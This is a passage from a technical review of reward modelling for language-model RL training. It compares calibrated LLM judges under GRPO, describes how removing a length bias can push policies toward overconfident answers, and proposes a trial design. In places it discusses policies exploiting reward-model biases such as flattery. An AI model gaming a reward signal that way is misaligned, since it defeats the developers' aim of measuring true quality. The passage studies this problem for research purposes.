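Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, changed only the reward between training runs. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems, using GRPO without the division. Two of the rewards came from the same 27-billion-parameter language model, which judged whether each final answer was correct without seeing the solution. The ordinary judge used the probabilities that the language model gave to the letters for "correct" and "incorrect". The decision model used an additional output layer trained to make many kinds of decisions. The researchers averaged both judges' outputs over the order of the options and recalibrated both judges on 1,024 labeled answers from other models.

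| Reward | Calibration error | Correct answer outscores wrong one | Finds the only correct answer among eight | MATH500 problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | | | 72.2% |
| Random | | 50% | 12.5% | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 0.141 | 94.3% | 52.3% | 75.5% |
| Decision model | 0.074 | 95.6% | 59.3% | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 0 | 100% | 100% | 76.9% |

The decision model ranked answers better than the other judge and had about half the calibration error. Recalibration cannot have caused the better ranking, since both judges were recalibrated and the order of each judge's scores stayed the same. The new output layer must have drawn more information from the same network. Ranking and calibration improved together, so the trial cannot show which of them helped the policy.

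Training with the decision model produced a policy with a solve rate 1.3 points higher than training with the ordinary judge did (95 percent interval −0.5 to 3.1). Agnihotri and Kapoor say the difference was small because in 57 percent of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so there was nothing to rank.

GRPO also discards part of the improvement in calibration, because subtracting the group average removes any offset shared by the whole group. On average, the ordinary judge's probabilities were about 0.11 below the true accuracy and the decision model's were about 0.05 below. The squares of these offsets differ by about 0.01, so about a third of the improvement in Brier score, from 0.106 to 0.077, could not have helped the policy.

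There was also little room for improvement, since even the answer key, which ranks perfectly, beat the ordinary judge by only 1.4 points. The experiment could detect the 2.7-point gap between a random reward and the ordinary judge, but it was too small to detect differences between good judges. The company that makes the decision model carried out the experiment, with one run per reward.

The decision model did worse on 1,758 problems that the base policy mostly failed. In that run, wrong answers also earned partial credit for the steps before their first error. Correct answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a gap of 0.32, compared with 1 for the answer key. The policy scored 74.1 percent on MATH500, compared with 75.3 percent with the answer key, a difference that could be due to chance.

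The decision model had also become overconfident. It gave answers an average probability of 0.28, but only 17 percent were correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating it on about a hundred hard examples but did not test this. Lowering every probability by 0.11 would leave the GRPO updates unchanged. To change the updates, recalibration would have to widen the gaps between probabilities within each group. Widening the gaps uniformly would work much like using a smaller β and would not correct mistakes in ranking.

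### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Removing a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, can also improve a reward model's ranking. But when Lamparth and colleagues penalized length, the policy became more confident and less accurate on open-ended questions. They trained with penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens, using four random seeds for each. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed the same, so testing on MMLU alone would not have revealed this harm.

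A small model shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward model's score is

score = gold reward + length + 0.5 × confidence

where all three quantities are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Longer answers tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.5, and the gold reward is unrelated to both. The ideal KL-penalized policy changes the average of any feature by its covariance with the score, divided by β.

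| | With the length bonus | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the gold reward | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Change in length at β = 1 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Change in confidence at β = 1 | 0 | +0.5 |

With the bonus, the pressure toward long, cautious answers exactly cancels the pressure toward confident ones. Removing the bonus improves the correlation, so it looks like a success in an audit of the base policy's answers. But it also leaves nothing to offset the pressure toward confidence. If very confident answers are more often wrong, the gold reward can fall as the policy moves toward them.

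Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They reviewed 30 published attempts to remove biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that the bias was gone and that no other had replaced it. They recommend starting from at least two policies, optimizing each against the corrected reward by best-of-n or training, and measuring several features of the new answers as well as their quality.

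The length penalty also changed the scale of the reward. If answer lengths for a prompt have a standard deviation of 100 tokens, a penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens alone has a standard deviation of 8 points. Lamparth and colleagues note that removing a feature changes the size of the reward and therefore how hard a policy with a fixed β optimizes it. Some of the harm in their trial may have come from stronger optimization, unless the training algorithm divided the reward by its standard deviation. Comparing policies at equal KL would show how much of the harm came from this.

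### Effect sizes and the missing trial

Percentages from different tests are not comparable, so effect sizes can only be compared within a single study. The study of fast programs has the widest range of such comparisons. Replacing a linear reward with a logarithmic one changed the share of fast programs by at most 0.2 points. Better tests, which improved the ranking of programs by speed, increased the benefit of the runtime reward by 1.0 to 1.2 points. Halving the part of the reward that depended on speed led to a loss of 2.3 points, and replacing the graded reward with pass or fail led to a gain of 6.4 points.

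Better ranking therefore had a larger effect than a mild change to the reward curve, but the largest effect came from a cutoff, which added no information about which program was faster. This is not evidence that ordinary recalibration is more useful, because a cutoff changes the relative gaps between rewards, while a multiplier and a shift preserve them. The rewards in this study were also noisy measurements of speed, and a policy cannot exploit timing noise as it can exploit a reward model's bias toward flattery.

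None of these trials compares a rescaled reward model with one that ranks better under the same policy and human gold reward. Such a trial would need at least four reward models: an original, a recalibrated copy of it, a model that ranks answers better, and a copy of that better model with its scores stretched to match the original's scale error. A fifth could have scores that are too far apart on some kinds of prompt and too close together on others. Researchers would train several policies on each reward model, with different random seeds, and people would rate the policies' answers at several points during training.

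The trial should compare the policies at a fixed β and at equal KL, because in the normal case recalibration with one multiplier can help only at a fixed β. At equal KL, raising the within-prompt correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 should increase the gain in gold reward by 20 percent, and scale errors that differ between prompts should still do harm. If recalibration with one multiplier still delayed the fall in gold reward at equal KL, the normal case would omit something important about scale.
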